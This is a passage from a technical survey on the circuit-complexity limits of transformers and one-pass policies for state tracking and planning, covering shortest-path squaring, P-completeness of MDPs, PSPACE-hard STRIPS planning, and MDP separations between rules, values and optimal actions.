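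The constant-depth method for four cups comes from a theorem of Krohn and Rhodes that every solvable system decomposes into simple counters and memory cells arranged in a fixed order. Liu, Ash and colleagues show that no such method works for a non-solvable system, unless TC0 = NC1. Their lower bound covers transformers of polynomial width and logarithmic precision.

TC0 ≠ NC1 rules out a constant number of layers. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) claims it also proves that about log T layers are necessary, but it does not. A lookup table can merge about log T shuffles at once and still have polynomial size, because 120^(c log T) is a fixed power of T. Circuits built from such tables need only about log T / log log T rounds.

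### State tracking in trained networks

Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to track 19 systems over random sequences of 100 events. For every system, including the shuffles of five objects, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. These results are compatible with the lower bound, because merging 100 shuffles in pairs takes only seven rounds.

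The learned shortcuts generalized poorly. On the light switch, accuracy fell when presses were rarer or more frequent than in training, and fell sharply when sequences were longer. A recurrent network stayed perfect in both tests. A transformer that counts the presses and has learned which totals are even may have no way to classify a total it didn't see in training. Circuit complexity doesn't explain this failure, since one layer is enough for the switch.

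Merrill and colleagues compared three systems of 60 elements each, so that only the way the elements combine would differ:

- A5, the even permutations of five objects, which is non-solvable
- A4 × Z5, which is solvable, although the order of events matters
- Z60, addition on a dial with 60 positions

The experiments measured the fewest layers needed for more than 90 per cent accuracy on sequences of up to about 20 elements. One recurrent layer was enough for all three systems at every length. Transformers and the state-space models S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the A5 sequences grew, as expected from their membership in TC0.

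However, these architectures also needed more layers for longer A4 × Z5 sequences, even though TC0 circuits can solve that task. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the architectures may be unable to express the TC0 solution, or that training may fail to find it. Needing more layers for longer sequences therefore does not show that a task lies outside TC0. A range of one to four layers is also too narrow to distinguish logarithmic growth from other patterns.

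Some newer models do track five objects with a fixed number of layers. Merrill and colleagues changed S4 so that it updates its state with a full matrix that depends on the current input, and one layer of the modified model learned the A5 task. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and PD-SSM as later linear recurrent models with this ability. Their fixed-size state limits how much they can recall from a long input, which is one reason for combining them with attention layers.

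Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, presented the permutations as program code with occasional print statements that reveal part of the state. Linear recurrent models that can track states did well, but transformers still failed. The linear models could do worse than non-linear ones when the actions were not fully visible. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) reports, in line with the theory, that a language model usually reads each event correctly but has difficulty composing the events.

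### Finding the best route

The cup game has a fixed set of arrangements, and only the log grows. If the environment's table is part of the input, the number of states can grow too. Even when every state has exactly one outgoing arrow, deciding whether the trail from s reaches t is complete for L under AC0 reductions, according to *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. The problem therefore lies outside TC0 unless TC0 = L.

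When there are several actions to choose from but no chance, planning means finding the cheapest route. A parallel method starts with a matrix D in which D[i,j] is the cost of going from state i to state j in one step. The entry is 0 if i = j and infinite if no action leads from i to j. The best cost with at most two steps is

D₂[i,j] = min over k of (D[i,k] + D[k,j])

Here k is the state in the middle of the route. The formula is matrix multiplication with addition in place of multiplication and a minimum in place of the sum, written (min, +). Squaring D₂ this way gives the best costs with at most four steps, and each further squaring doubles that limit.

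In the following four-state example, a cell with three numbers gives the best cost with at most one, two and four steps. A cell with one number means that all three costs are the same.

| From | To A | To B | To C | To D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 9, 5, 5 | ∞, 10, 6 |
| B | ∞, 14, 8 | 0 | 3 | 10, 4, 4 |
| C | ∞, 5, 5 | ∞, ∞, 7 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 4 | ∞, 6, 6 | ∞, 13, 9 | 0 |

No single step leads from A to D. The best two-step route goes through C and has a weight of 9 + 1 = 10. The second squaring joins the two-step routes and finds A→B→C→D, which has a weight of 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. To pick an action in A, the agent adds the weight of each step to the weight of the best route from there to D. The total is 2 + 4 = 6 for B and 9 + 1 = 10 for C, so the agent should choose B, which has the lower total.

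Ten squarings cover all routes of up to 1,024 steps. If no loop has a negative total cost, some lowest-cost route visits no state twice, so ten squarings are enough for 1,025 states. Each squaring takes constant depth, because all the additions can run in parallel and a circuit can find a minimum by comparing every pair of candidates. For m states, the computation has depth proportional to log m, which puts the problem in NC. The method saves time but does more total work. With 1,000 states, each squaring requires a billion additions.

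The same doubling handles rewards. Let M_t[i,j] be the largest discounted reward that an agent can collect in exactly t steps from i to j. Then

M_2t[i,j] = max over k of (M_t[i,k] + γ^t M_t[k,j])

In a deterministic problem with an infinite horizon, some optimal plan reaches a loop and repeats it forever. A loop of c steps starting at k is worth M_c[k,k]/(1 − γ^c), so an optimal plan can be found by comparing all loops of at most m steps and the best ways to reach them. For the average reward per step, the values to compare are M_c[k,k]/c with γ set to 1. This agrees with a theorem in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) that the deterministic cases of the finite-horizon, discounted and average-cost problems can all be solved very fast in parallel.

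Liu, Preechakul and colleagues argue that computing a return is inherently serial, because the state after i steps can hardly be found in fewer than about i steps of computation. They support this with cellular automata and physical simulations, where short rules describe an enormous number of states. But when the transition table is written out in full, repeatedly squaring the table finds that state in about log i rounds.

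Nobody knows how to reduce the depth from log m to a constant. With a choice of actions, deciding whether any route leads from s to t is NL-complete, so a constant-depth solution would imply TC0 = NL. Choosing the best action is at least as hard. To see this, suppose an added starting state offers a choice between a sure reward of ½ and a move to s, with a reward of 1 on reaching t. Without discounting, moving to s is better exactly when a route exists, and the wrong choice always earns ½ less than the right one.

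Squaring also explains why the cup game is easier than searching for routes. The UMass lecture notes *NC1 and Barrington's Theorem* solve both kinds of problem by guessing the middle point of a path. Any state could be the middle point of a route, while a program of width five has only five candidates. Two-input gates can test five candidates in constant depth but need depth log m to test m candidates.

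### Choice and chance together

Chance on its own does not prevent fast parallel computation. If somebody has already fixed the policy, the expected rewards satisfy V = r + γPV, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities. This is a system of linear equations, which NC circuits can solve. Doubling works here too, because

I + γP + (γP)² + (γP)³ = (I + γP)(I + (γP)²)

and every further factor doubles the number of steps that the sum covers. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, classified the evaluation and existence of policies for many kinds of policy and representation. Their results range from probabilistic and nondeterministic logarithmic space, both highly parallel, to exponential space.

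The doubling method fails when the problem involves both choice and chance. With choice alone, an m × m matrix summarizes any number of steps, and with chance alone, a matrix and a vector do. With both, the agent can choose a different action after every chance outcome. Suppose a state has two actions, each action leads to one of ten states at random, and each of those states also has two actions. A two-step plan consists of a first action and a choice for each of the ten results, so there are 2 × 2^10 = 2,048 plans. The first state's value is the maximum of up to 2,048 linear functions of the values two steps later, and the number of functions can grow exponentially with more steps.

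Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that computing an optimal policy is P-complete for finite-horizon, discounted and average-cost MDPs. Dynamic programming solves the finite-horizon problem in polynomial time, and linear programming does the same for the other two. The finite-horizon result assumes that the number of steps is at most polynomial in the size of the table describing the MDP. If the horizon is given in binary, it can be exponentially large, and computing an optimal policy is then EXPTIME-complete.

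### From a circuit to an MDP

A short reduction from the circuit value problem explains the hardness. It starts from a monotone circuit, which has only AND and OR gates. Evaluating monotone circuits is still P-complete, because any circuit can be made monotone by replacing each wire with a pair that carries a bit and its negation. A NOT gate then just swaps the two wires, and the negation of an AND is an OR of the negated inputs.

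The MDP has a state for every gate and every input bit, and the agent moves from the output gate towards the inputs:

- At an OR gate, the agent chooses which of the gate's two inputs to go to.
- At an AND gate, a fair coin decides.
- At an input bit, the process ends with a reward of 1 if the bit is 1 and a reward of 0 otherwise.

If the circuit outputs 1, the agent can always reach a reward of 1. A true OR gate has at least one true input, which the agent can choose, and both inputs of a true AND gate are true, so the coin flip always leads to a true input. The value of the output gate is therefore exactly 1.

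If the circuit outputs 0, the value is at most 1 − 2^(−k), where k is the largest number of AND gates on any path, so it is less than 1. At a false OR gate both inputs are false, so choosing between them doesn't help. At a false AND gate at least one input is false, and the coin leads to that input with probability ½. Each AND gate on the path therefore at most halves the value's distance from 1.

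Adding a starting state can make the action itself hard to choose. In that state, the agent either enters the circuit at its output gate or takes a sure payoff of 1 − 2^(−(k+1)), which is halfway between 1 and the highest possible value when the circuit outputs 0. Entering is therefore best exactly when the circuit outputs 1, so any policy that always makes the right first choice also evaluates the circuit.

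One example is the circuit from the background section with one more AND gate at the end. Its inputs x1 and x3 are both 1, and its gates g1 and g3 together compute NOT (x1 AND x2), which in monotone form is (NOT x1) OR (NOT x2).

| State | Who decides | Value if x2 = 0 | Value if x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g2 = x2 OR x3 | Agent | 1 | 1 |
| g3 = (NOT x1) OR (NOT x2) | Agent | 1 | 0 |
| g4 = g2 AND g3 | Coin | 1 | 1/2 |
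| g5 = g4 AND x1 | Coin | 1 | 3/4 |
| g6 = g5 AND x3 | Coin | 1 | 7/8 |
| Start | Agent | 1, by entering | 15/16, by taking the sure payoff |

With three AND levels, a false circuit is worth at most 7/8, and the example reaches this limit when x2 = 1. The sure payoff of 15/16 is then better than entering, but entering is better when x2 = 0, so a single input bit at the far end of the circuit changes the best first action.

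Constant-depth circuits can compute this reduction because each row of the table depends on only one gate. Finding k might take more depth, but the formula for the sure payoff can use the total number of gates instead. If a fixed-depth transformer always picked the best first action, it would therefore follow that TC0 = P, which is stronger than L = P.

The construction also extends to discounted and average rewards. Each state has one copy for each time step, and an agent that reaches an input bit or chooses the sure payoff waits until a common final step. All rewards then arrive at the same time, so discounting multiplies them by the same factor and doesn't change which choice is better. For average rewards, the process also returns to the start after each reward. Every round takes the same time, so making the better first choice in each round gives the best average.

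### Shared states

The hardness depends on states that the agent can reach in several ways. If every gate feeds only one other gate, the circuit is a tree, which is equivalent to a Boolean formula. Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought*, study a class of tree-shaped questions that includes Boolean formulas. A transformer with L − 1 layers can answer all such questions of depth L, and no constant number of layers is enough unless TC0 = NC1. Evaluating a Boolean formula is NC1-complete, so it parallelizes well but is probably too hard for a fixed-depth network.

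The same holds for decision trees with arbitrary rewards and probabilities. If x is the unknown value of one branch and the values of the other branches are known, the value at any point above it has the form max(a, bx + c), with b at least 0. Putting one such function inside another gives a function of the same form:

max(a′, b′ max(a, bx + c) + c′) = max(max(a′, b′a + c′), b′bx + b′c + c′)

Three numbers are therefore enough to summarize any stretch of the tree, however long, and standard parallel methods can evaluate the whole tree in about log n rounds. This puts evaluating a written-out game tree with chance moves in NC, even though the general planning problem is P-complete. Unfolding an MDP with shared states into a tree may make it exponentially larger. For example, if there are 30 layers of two states, and each state can lead to either state in the next layer, the table has 60 states,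 but the tree unfolded from one starting state has 2^29 paths.

### The shrinking gap

A wrong first choice in the reduction can lower the payoff by as little as 2^(−(k+1)), where k is the number of AND levels. This is 1/16 for three levels, 1/2,048 for ten, and about 4 × 10^(−31) for a hundred. The payoff is easy to write down because it takes only k + 1 bits, but such a difference would be hard to detect from the reward signal during training.

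Restricting the circuits to c log₂ n AND levels would keep the loss at 1/(2n^c) or more, but it would also remove the P-completeness, unless NC = P. A parallel algorithm can evaluate such a circuit one AND level at a time. Between levels, it only has to find which OR gates lead to a true gate through other OR gates, which is a graph reachability problem. Solving it takes depth proportional to log n, so c log₂ n levels take depth proportional to log² n, and the problem is in NC. This reduction therefore proves that choosing the exactly optimal action is P-complete, but it leaves open whether a constant-depth policy can be nearly optimal.

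## Placing the decision problem when the environment is described by rules or fixed in the weights

Writing out an environment as a table is practical only when it has few states. Twenty yes-or-no variables have 2^20 combinations, about a million, and each further variable doubles the number. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2004) gives the example of ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. A few lines of rules describe this environment, but its transition table needs a probability for every action and every pair of states, which comes to 10 × 2^20 entries, about ten million.

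Complexity classes measure time and memory against the length of the input, so the same planning task can change class when rules replace the table. If n variables produce N = 2^n states, an algorithm whose running time is a power of N takes time exponential in n, and memory proportional to log N becomes memory proportional to n. Finding a route in a deterministic environment therefore goes from NL-complete to PSPACE-complete, and planning when actions have random outcomes goes from P-complete to EXPTIME-complete. If the horizon is polynomial in n, planning with random outcomes drops to PSPACE-complete under rules, because a program can explore the possible futures one at a time and store only the current one. These are worst-case results, and some sets of rules may describe easy problems.

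### Planning from rules

The standard formal model is propositional STRIPS planning. A state is a list of facts, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and postconditions, which are the facts it makes true or false. PLANSAT is the problem of deciding whether any sequence of actions leads from a given starting state to a state that satisfies all the given goals. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that PLANSAT is PSPACE-complete.

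Planning is difficult partly because plans can be exponentially long. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2012) describes a binary counter with one action per bit. Action a_i requires bit i to be 0 and all lower bits to be 1, and it sets bit i to 1 and the lower bits to 0. With 20 bits, counting from zero to all ones takes 1,048,575 actions, although 20 short rules describe the whole environment.

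Deciding whether such a plan exists does not require the exponential memory needed to store it. Bylander's algorithm picks a state for the middle of the plan and checks each half in the same way, until at most one action remains. Squaring a table also uses midpoints, but handles them all in parallel. Bylander's algorithm tries them one at a time and reuses the memory. With 20 variables, it stores about 20 midpoints of 20 bits each, plus some bookkeeping, but may have to make about 2^420 checks.

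Bylander proves hardness by translating a Turing machine into actions. Facts record the machine's internal state, its head position and the symbol on each tape square. Each action performs one transition at one square, and the goal is to reach the accepting state. A machine that uses polynomially many squares can be encoded with polynomially many actions, so a planner that always answered correctly could solve every problem in PSPACE. *Computational Complexity of Planning* (Helmert and Röger, 2025) gives the same classification for deciding whether a plan exists within a given cost.

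Simplifying the rules does not always make PLANSAT easier. It remains PSPACE-complete if every action has only one postcondition, and also if every action has only one precondition. It becomes NP-complete if actions can make facts true but never false, because the shortest plan then has no more actions than there are facts. If all preconditions are positive and each action changes a single fact, PLANSAT is solvable in polynomial time.

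A slightly modified version of the blocks world, in which an agent rearranges stacks of blocks, falls into this polynomial case. The agent can put every block on the table and then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. But finding the shortest plan in the blocks world is NP-hard, so rewarding the agent for finishing quickly, rather than just for finishing, can move nearly the same task into a different complexity class. Bylander's classification still has a gap. Planning is NP-hard when every action has one precondition and one effect, but *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody knows whether it is NP-complete.

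### Hidden states and board games

Hidden information can make planning this hard even when the environment is given as a full table. In a partially observed MDP, the agent receives observations that may fit several states, so its best action can depend on everything it has observed. The decision problem is whether some policy earns at least a given expected reward within a given number of steps, where the number of steps is at most polynomial in the size of the table. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that this finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete. If the agent receives no observations, the problem is NP-complete.

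A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. The environment secretly picks one clause at random from a list of m clauses, which are conditions such as "x1 or not x2 or x3". The agent then sets x1, a coin flip sets x2, the agent sets x3, and so on through k variables. The agent sees the coin flips but not the clause, and it earns a reward of 1 if the clause comes out true. Each state records only the clause, the current variable and whether the clause is already true, so about 2mk states are enough. The agent can be certain of the reward exactly when it has a strategy that makes every clause true whatever the coin does. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is the quantified Boolean formula problem, the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

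The limit on the number of steps matters because, according to *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, no algorithm can decide whether a good enough policy exists for partially observed MDPs with an infinite horizon.

Board games have compact rules and an exponential number of positions. Their classifications all concern a given position on a board that may be of any size:

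| Game | Question | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Can the player push every box onto a target square? | PSPACE-complete |
| Hex | Can the player to move force a win? | PSPACE-complete |
| Chess, with no limit on the length of a game | Can White force a win? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Go, with the basic ko rule | Can the player to move force a win? | EXPTIME-complete |

Joseph Culberson classified Sokoban in 1997, Stefan Reisch classified Hex in 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein classified chess the same year, and J. M. Robson classified Go in 1983. The results for chess and Go depend on the exact rules. If a draw rule ends every chess game after polynomially many moves, the problem is in PSPACE. Go's basic ko rule forbids immediately recreating the previous position. Some rule sets forbid recreating any earlier position, and the exact class of Go under those rules is still open.

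### A limit that needs no conjecture

For PSPACE-hard decision problems, one can prove a limit on one-pass policies without assuming that TC0 ≠ P. Suppose that a single log-precision transformer, with fixed weights and a fixed number of layers, always picked the best action in a family of problems where picking the best action is PSPACE-hard. The contradiction takes four steps:

1. By the theorem of Merrill and Sabharwal, the transformer computes a function in uniform TC0.
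2. Uniform TC0 lies inside L, so a program with memory proportional to log n could pick the same actions.
3. Every problem in PSPACE reduces to this one in logarithmic memory. Running the reduction and then the program still takes only logarithmic memory, so all of PSPACE would be in L.
4. The space hierarchy theorem proves that L is strictly smaller than PSPACE.

No such transformer exists, therefore, whatever the truth about P and NP. The conclusion would hold even if P turned out to equal PSPACE.

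The third step is worth checking for each new problem because some definitions of PSPACE-hardness allow any polynomial-time reduction. With such a reduction, the argument would show only that P = PSPACE, which nobody has ruled out. Bylander's translation of Turing machines is simple enough to carry out in logarithmic memory.

The hard problem must also be a choice of action, but PLANSAT is only the problem of deciding whether a plan exists. As in route finding, we can let the agent choose at the start between a sure reward of ½ and seeking the goals. A policy that always makes the right first choice then also solves PLANSAT.

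The rules of Hex offer no such option. A network that always found a winning move could still be used to determine who can win, by letting it play both sides to the end, which takes at most n² moves. But this procedure has to store the board, which takes more than logarithmic memory. Because it runs in polynomial time, it shows only that a perfect one-pass Hex player would imply P = PSPACE. For ordinary Hex, the argument therefore still depends on the conjecture that P ≠ PSPACE, which is very safe.

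None of this implies a limit for chess on the fixed 8 × 8 board, because a large enough lookup table could hold every best move.

### One environment, learned in advance

A trained chess network takes only the position as input, and training builds whatever it needs of the rules into the weights. The hardness of planning when the rules are given as input does not show that the network's task is hard, because training could do the difficult computation once and store the result. For example, it is hard to colour the points of a graph with three colours so that no two neighbours match, but a colouring that has already been found is short to write down and easy to use. Liberatore gives the more extreme example of the halting problem, which no program can solve for all programs, although the answer for any one program is a single bit.

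Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis argued in 1987 that an agent in a partially observed MDP probably could not follow an optimal policy using polynomial time and memory at each decision, even after unlimited precomputation.

Allender, Arora and colleagues proved a similar limit for environments in which the agent receives the full state (*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, 2002). They consider one environment for each size n and allow any policy that a polynomial-size circuit can compute. These policies include networks trained separately for each size, with any polynomial number of layers and unlimited training time.

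The result assumes that PSPACE is not contained in P/poly, the class of problems that non-uniform polynomial-size circuits can solve. Under this assumption, there is a fixed family of environments such that, for any polynomials p and q, there are infinitely many n for which no circuit of size p(n) computes a policy that earns more than 1/q(n) of the optimal expected reward.

The environments are simple. They are factored MDPs, in which the state consists of many variables and each variable's next value depends on the action and a constant number of variables. The reward depends on a single bit of the state.

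Allender and colleagues build these environments from Arthur-Merlin games. Arthur can flip coins and run polynomial-time computations. Merlin has unlimited computing power and tries to convince Arthur that a string x has a certain property. Arthur sends random challenges, Merlin replies, and after polynomially many rounds Arthur accepts or rejects. If x has the property, Merlin has a strategy that always makes Arthur accept. If it does not, Arthur almost certainly rejects, whatever Merlin replies. A theorem by Adi Shamir, which builds on work by Carsten Lund and others, shows that every property in PSPACE has such a game.

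In the MDP, Arthur is the environment and the agent plays Merlin. The state is the full contents of Arthur's memory, including x. At some steps the agent's action is the next bit of Merlin's reply, while at others the action has no effect and a coin flip or one step of Arthur's computation determines the next state. The agent earns a reward of 1 if Arthur accepts. The best expected reward from the starting state for x is therefore 1 if x has the property and close to 0 if it doesn't.

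Suppose that a small circuit always earned at least a hundredth of the optimum. We could then test x by playing 200 games with this circuit as Merlin and answering yes if Arthur ever accepts. If x has the property, Arthur rejects in all 200 games with probability at most 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. If x lacks the property and Arthur wrongly accepts with probability 2^(−50) in each game, the chance of a wrong yes is about 2 × 10^(−13). The test fits into a polynomial-size circuit with random inputs, which can be replaced by a deterministic circuit of polynomial size. The property would then be in P/poly, which is a contradiction if we choose a PSPACE property outside P/poly.

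The Arthur-Merlin game lets the environment check the agent's claim about x in polynomially many steps, and makes it very hard for the agent to earn anything when the claim is false. A simpler environment could have the agent guess whether x has the property and then compute the answer to check the guess. But that computation might take exponentially many steps, and an agent that guessed at random would earn half the optimum.

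Allender and colleagues can choose the property so that every polynomial-size policy performs badly on a non-negligible fraction of states, not just a few rare ones. Under a stronger assumption, they also rule out policies that come within an exponential factor of the optimum.

Liberatore independently reached a related conclusion for exactly optimal policies. If every MDP described by rules, with a polynomial horizon, had an optimal policy of polynomial size, then NP would be contained in P/poly. The polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that starts with P and NP, would then collapse to its second level. The proof uses 3-SAT and also covers policies that depend on past states and any other polynomial-size data structure from which an agent could find its next action in polynomial time. Liberatore needs a stronger assumption than Allender and colleagues, because NP lies inside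 PSPACE, and his theorem does not cover approximately optimal policies.

Limiting the size of the policy makes finding a good one somewhat easier in theory, but the problem is still hard. Liberatore shows that even computing the expected reward of a given policy is a counting problem, as hard as deciding whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a formula. In practice, one can estimate the reward by running the policy many times, as in the test with 200 games.

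### Plans too long to write down

An agent can also follow a plan, which is a fixed list of actions. Bäckström and Jonsson asked whether exponentially long plans always have short descriptions from which one can read any chosen action in polynomial time. The plan for a binary counter has such a description, because the action at step t is a_i, where i is one more than the number of zeros at the end of t in binary. Step 12 is 1100 in binary, so its action is a_3.

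Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, some plans have no short description from which any chosen action can be found quickly. The proof uses a planning problem whose plan works through every 3-SAT instance of a given size and records at known positions whether each is satisfiable. Such a description of this plan would therefore be a short table of answers to an NP-complete problem. The same limit applies to macros, which are named sequences of actions that can contain other macros, because one can quickly find any chosen action in a plan made of macros. Macros compress the exponentially long solution of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into a few lines, but they cannot do this for every planning problem.

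This result applies to an agent that knows only the number of the current step. In the planning problem that Bäckström and Jonsson use for the proof, every state the agent reaches has at most one available action, so a policy that receives the state can easily choose what to do. The hard part is working out the state from the step number, just as the hard part of the cup game is working out the arrangement from the log. A program that produces the actions in order can follow the plan easily by keeping track of the state. Nobody knows whether every solvable planning problem has a plan that some small program can produce this way in polynomial time per action.

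One-pass policies are closer to what planning researchers call reactive plans, which assign an action to each state. Bäckström and Jonsson cite an earlier result by Peter Jonsson, Patrik Haslum and Christer Bäckström that reactive plans cannot in general be compact, efficient and correct at once.

### Too little depth, or too hard for any feasible computation

A fixed environment can also be hard for a one-pass policy solely because the network has too few layers. Suppose the state contains a circuit and the bits on its input wires. The agent guesses whether the circuit outputs 0 or 1. The environment then evaluates the circuit in small steps, as a Turing machine would, and gives a reward of 1 if the guess was right. A single fixed-depth transformer that always guessed correctly would solve the circuit value problem, so TC0 would equal P. An agent that can compute for polynomially many steps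 before it guesses can evaluate the gates in order and always be right.

The same is true whenever finding the best action is in P but outside TC0. Some polynomial-time algorithm then solves the problem, and enough serial computation to run it removes the limit. For a PSPACE-complete problem, polynomial-time computation restores optimality only if P = PSPACE. For an EXPTIME-complete problem it cannot, because the time hierarchy theorem proves that P is smaller than EXPTIME. In n × n chess with no limit on game length, for example, no polynomial-time search can determine the winner of every position. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2000) similarly notes that optimal policies for some very compactly described MDPs provably cannot be computed in polynomial time.

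In the environments Allender and colleagues study, adding layers, repeating layers or writing out reasoning cannot make a network's decisions even approximately optimal if the total computation stays polynomial. Any such computation can be unrolled into a polynomial-size circuit, and their theorem covers all circuits of that size.

A large improvement from search is therefore weak evidence that depth was the only obstacle. On large Hex boards, a program with polynomial-time search must still misplay some positions unless P = PSPACE, even if it beats the same network without search in nearly every game. Attributing a shortfall to depth requires both a polynomial-time algorithm for the best action and a proof, usually conditional, that the problem lies outside TC0. The circuit-guessing environment and MDPs written out as tables meet both conditions. Hex and Sokoban on boards of any size are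 not known to meet both, although restricted sets of positions might.

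## Checking whether the best action or only its value is hard to compute

An environment's rules, best policy and value function can each belong to a different complexity class. A one-pass policy needs to compute just the best action, so complicated rules or a value function outside TC0 limit it only if they also make that action hard to compute.

### Easy rules with a harder value function

Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set out to explain why agents that learn an environment's rules often need less data than agents that learn its value function. They built environments whose transitions and rewards are in AC0 but whose value functions are not.

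In the simplest example, the state is a string of n bits, each action flips two chosen bits, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step when all bits are 0. Flipping two bits never changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so the agent can reach the reward exactly when that number is even. A circuit for the value function would therefore compute parity. Parity is proven to be outside AC0, so this separation does not rely on a conjecture.

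Their main construction, the majority MDP, adds a pointer to the bits. One action flips the bit under the pointer, and the other moves the pointer on. The agent earns 1 per step once the bits match a fixed target string and the pointer has reached its last position. With 7 bits, an episode lasts 15 steps. If 3 bits are wrong at the start, the agent needs 7 moves and 3 flips, which leaves 5 steps that pay. In general, with the pointer at its starting position, the value is

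V = n + 1 − (number of wrong bits)

Computing V is enough to tell whether more than half the bits are wrong, so V is outside AC0 too. To choose the best action, the agent only has to compare one bit with the target, flipping it if it is wrong and moving on otherwise. This policy appears in the proof by Zhu and colleagues, although their theorem is about the value function.

Feng and Zhong object that the gap is too small to matter for neural networks. The value function of the majority MDP is in TC0, and a feedforward network with a constant number of layers can compute it. Because the target string is fixed, the formula above is a linear function of the bits, so a single unit with no hidden layer can compute the value for these starting states. They therefore constructed one environment in which the best action is much harder to compute than this value function, and another in which only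 the value is that hard to compute.

### A first action that decides satisfiability

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to a formula's variables makes all of its clauses true. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". In the 3-SAT MDP, the state contains a formula with n clauses and up to n variables, the current assignment and a step counter. The agent first either gives up, which earns 0.5 at the end, or tries. If it tries, it sets the variables one by one, in order, and earns 1 if the final assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't.

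The rules are in AC0 because a circuit can look up the value of every variable in parallel, check each clause with an OR gate and combine the clauses with an AND gate. But trying is better than giving up exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a policy that always chose the right first action would solve an NP-complete problem.

With n = 3, take the clauses

- u1 or u2 or u3
- (not u1) or u2 or u3
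- not u2, written three times to fill the clause

The third clause forces u2 = 0. The first two then force u3 = 1, and u1 can be 0 or 1. Replacing the first two clauses with "u2 or u2 or u3" and adding "not u3", again written three times, makes the formula unsatisfiable, because one clause requires u2 or u3 to be true and the other two require both to be false.

| Formula | What the agent does | Reward | Loss against the best policy |
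|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | Tries, sets u2 = 0 and u3 = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Satisfiable | Gives up | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satisfiable | Tries, then sets u2 = 1 or u3 = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unsatisfiable | Gives up | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsatisfiable | Tries | 0 | 0.5 |

The loss from a wrong first action is 0.5, however many variables the formula has. In the coin-flipping MDP built from a circuit, by contrast, the loss could shrink exponentially as the circuit grew. The size of the loss does not determine how often a network has to make the mistake.

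Feng and Zhong conclude that no feedforward network or transformer with a constant number of layers and polynomial width can represent the best policy, assuming TC0 ≠ NP. This assumption is very safe because it follows from either TC0 ≠ P or P ≠ NP. They prove the same result for an environment built from any NP-complete problem, in which the agent chooses the branches of a nondeterministic Turing machine. The result also holds with some randomness, as in a variant where each attempt to set a variable fails with probability 1/3 but the agent has time to retry. With n attempts for each of n variables, the chance of setting them all correctly is at least (1 − 3^(−n))^n, about 0.89 for n = 3, so trying is still clearly better than 0.5 when the formula is satisfiable.

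The choices after the first one are hard too. The environment records each variable as the agent sets it, so the network gets a new forward pass for every variable. If a fixed-depth network always set the variables correctly, running it n times and checking the result would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. More forward passes don't help, because the whole computation is too long for any feasible agent. The 3-SAT MDP therefore proves that a one-pass policy must fail, but not that a shortage of layers is the reason.

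### A best policy that never needs the value

When the best action is hard to compute, its value is also hard to compute. Feng and Zhong note that a circuit given Q(s,a) for every action can find the best action by comparing all pairs, which takes constant depth if there are polynomially many actions. So if Q is in TC0, the best action is too. Their circuit-value MDP shows that the best action can be easy to compute even when its value is hard.

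The environment's state consists of a circuit with n nodes, some of which are constant input bits, and a list of the nodes' values, all unknown at first. Each action names a node. If the node is an input bit, or the values of its inputs are already known, the environment computes the node's value and records it in the list. After n well-chosen actions the list is complete, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if the output node's value is 1 and 0 otherwise.

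Feng and Zhong's proof depends on when the agent receives the reward. Their basic definition gives a reward of 1 at every step once the output node is known to be 1. An agent could then collect more reward by skipping nodes that the output doesn't depend on, so the simple policy in their proof would not always be optimal. The proof works if the reward is withheld until the list is complete, as it is in their version with random failures.

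The policy picks the lowest-numbered node whose value is unknown and whose inputs are known. A circuit can test every node in parallel and select the first that passes, so the policy is in AC0. The following table shows the policy applied to the five-gate circuit from the background section, with x1 = x3 = 1 and both settings of x2.

| Action | Node | Value if x2 = 0 | Value if x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
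| 1 | x1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | x2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | x3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | g1 = x1 AND x2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | g2 = x2 OR x3 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | g3 = NOT g1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | g4 = g2 AND g3 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | g5 = g4 AND x1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent takes the same eight actions in both cases, but earns 1 in one and 0 in the other. Computing the value before the first action requires evaluating the whole circuit, which is a P-complete problem. Feng and Zhong conclude that constant-depth networks of polynomial width cannot represent this value function unless TC0 = P.

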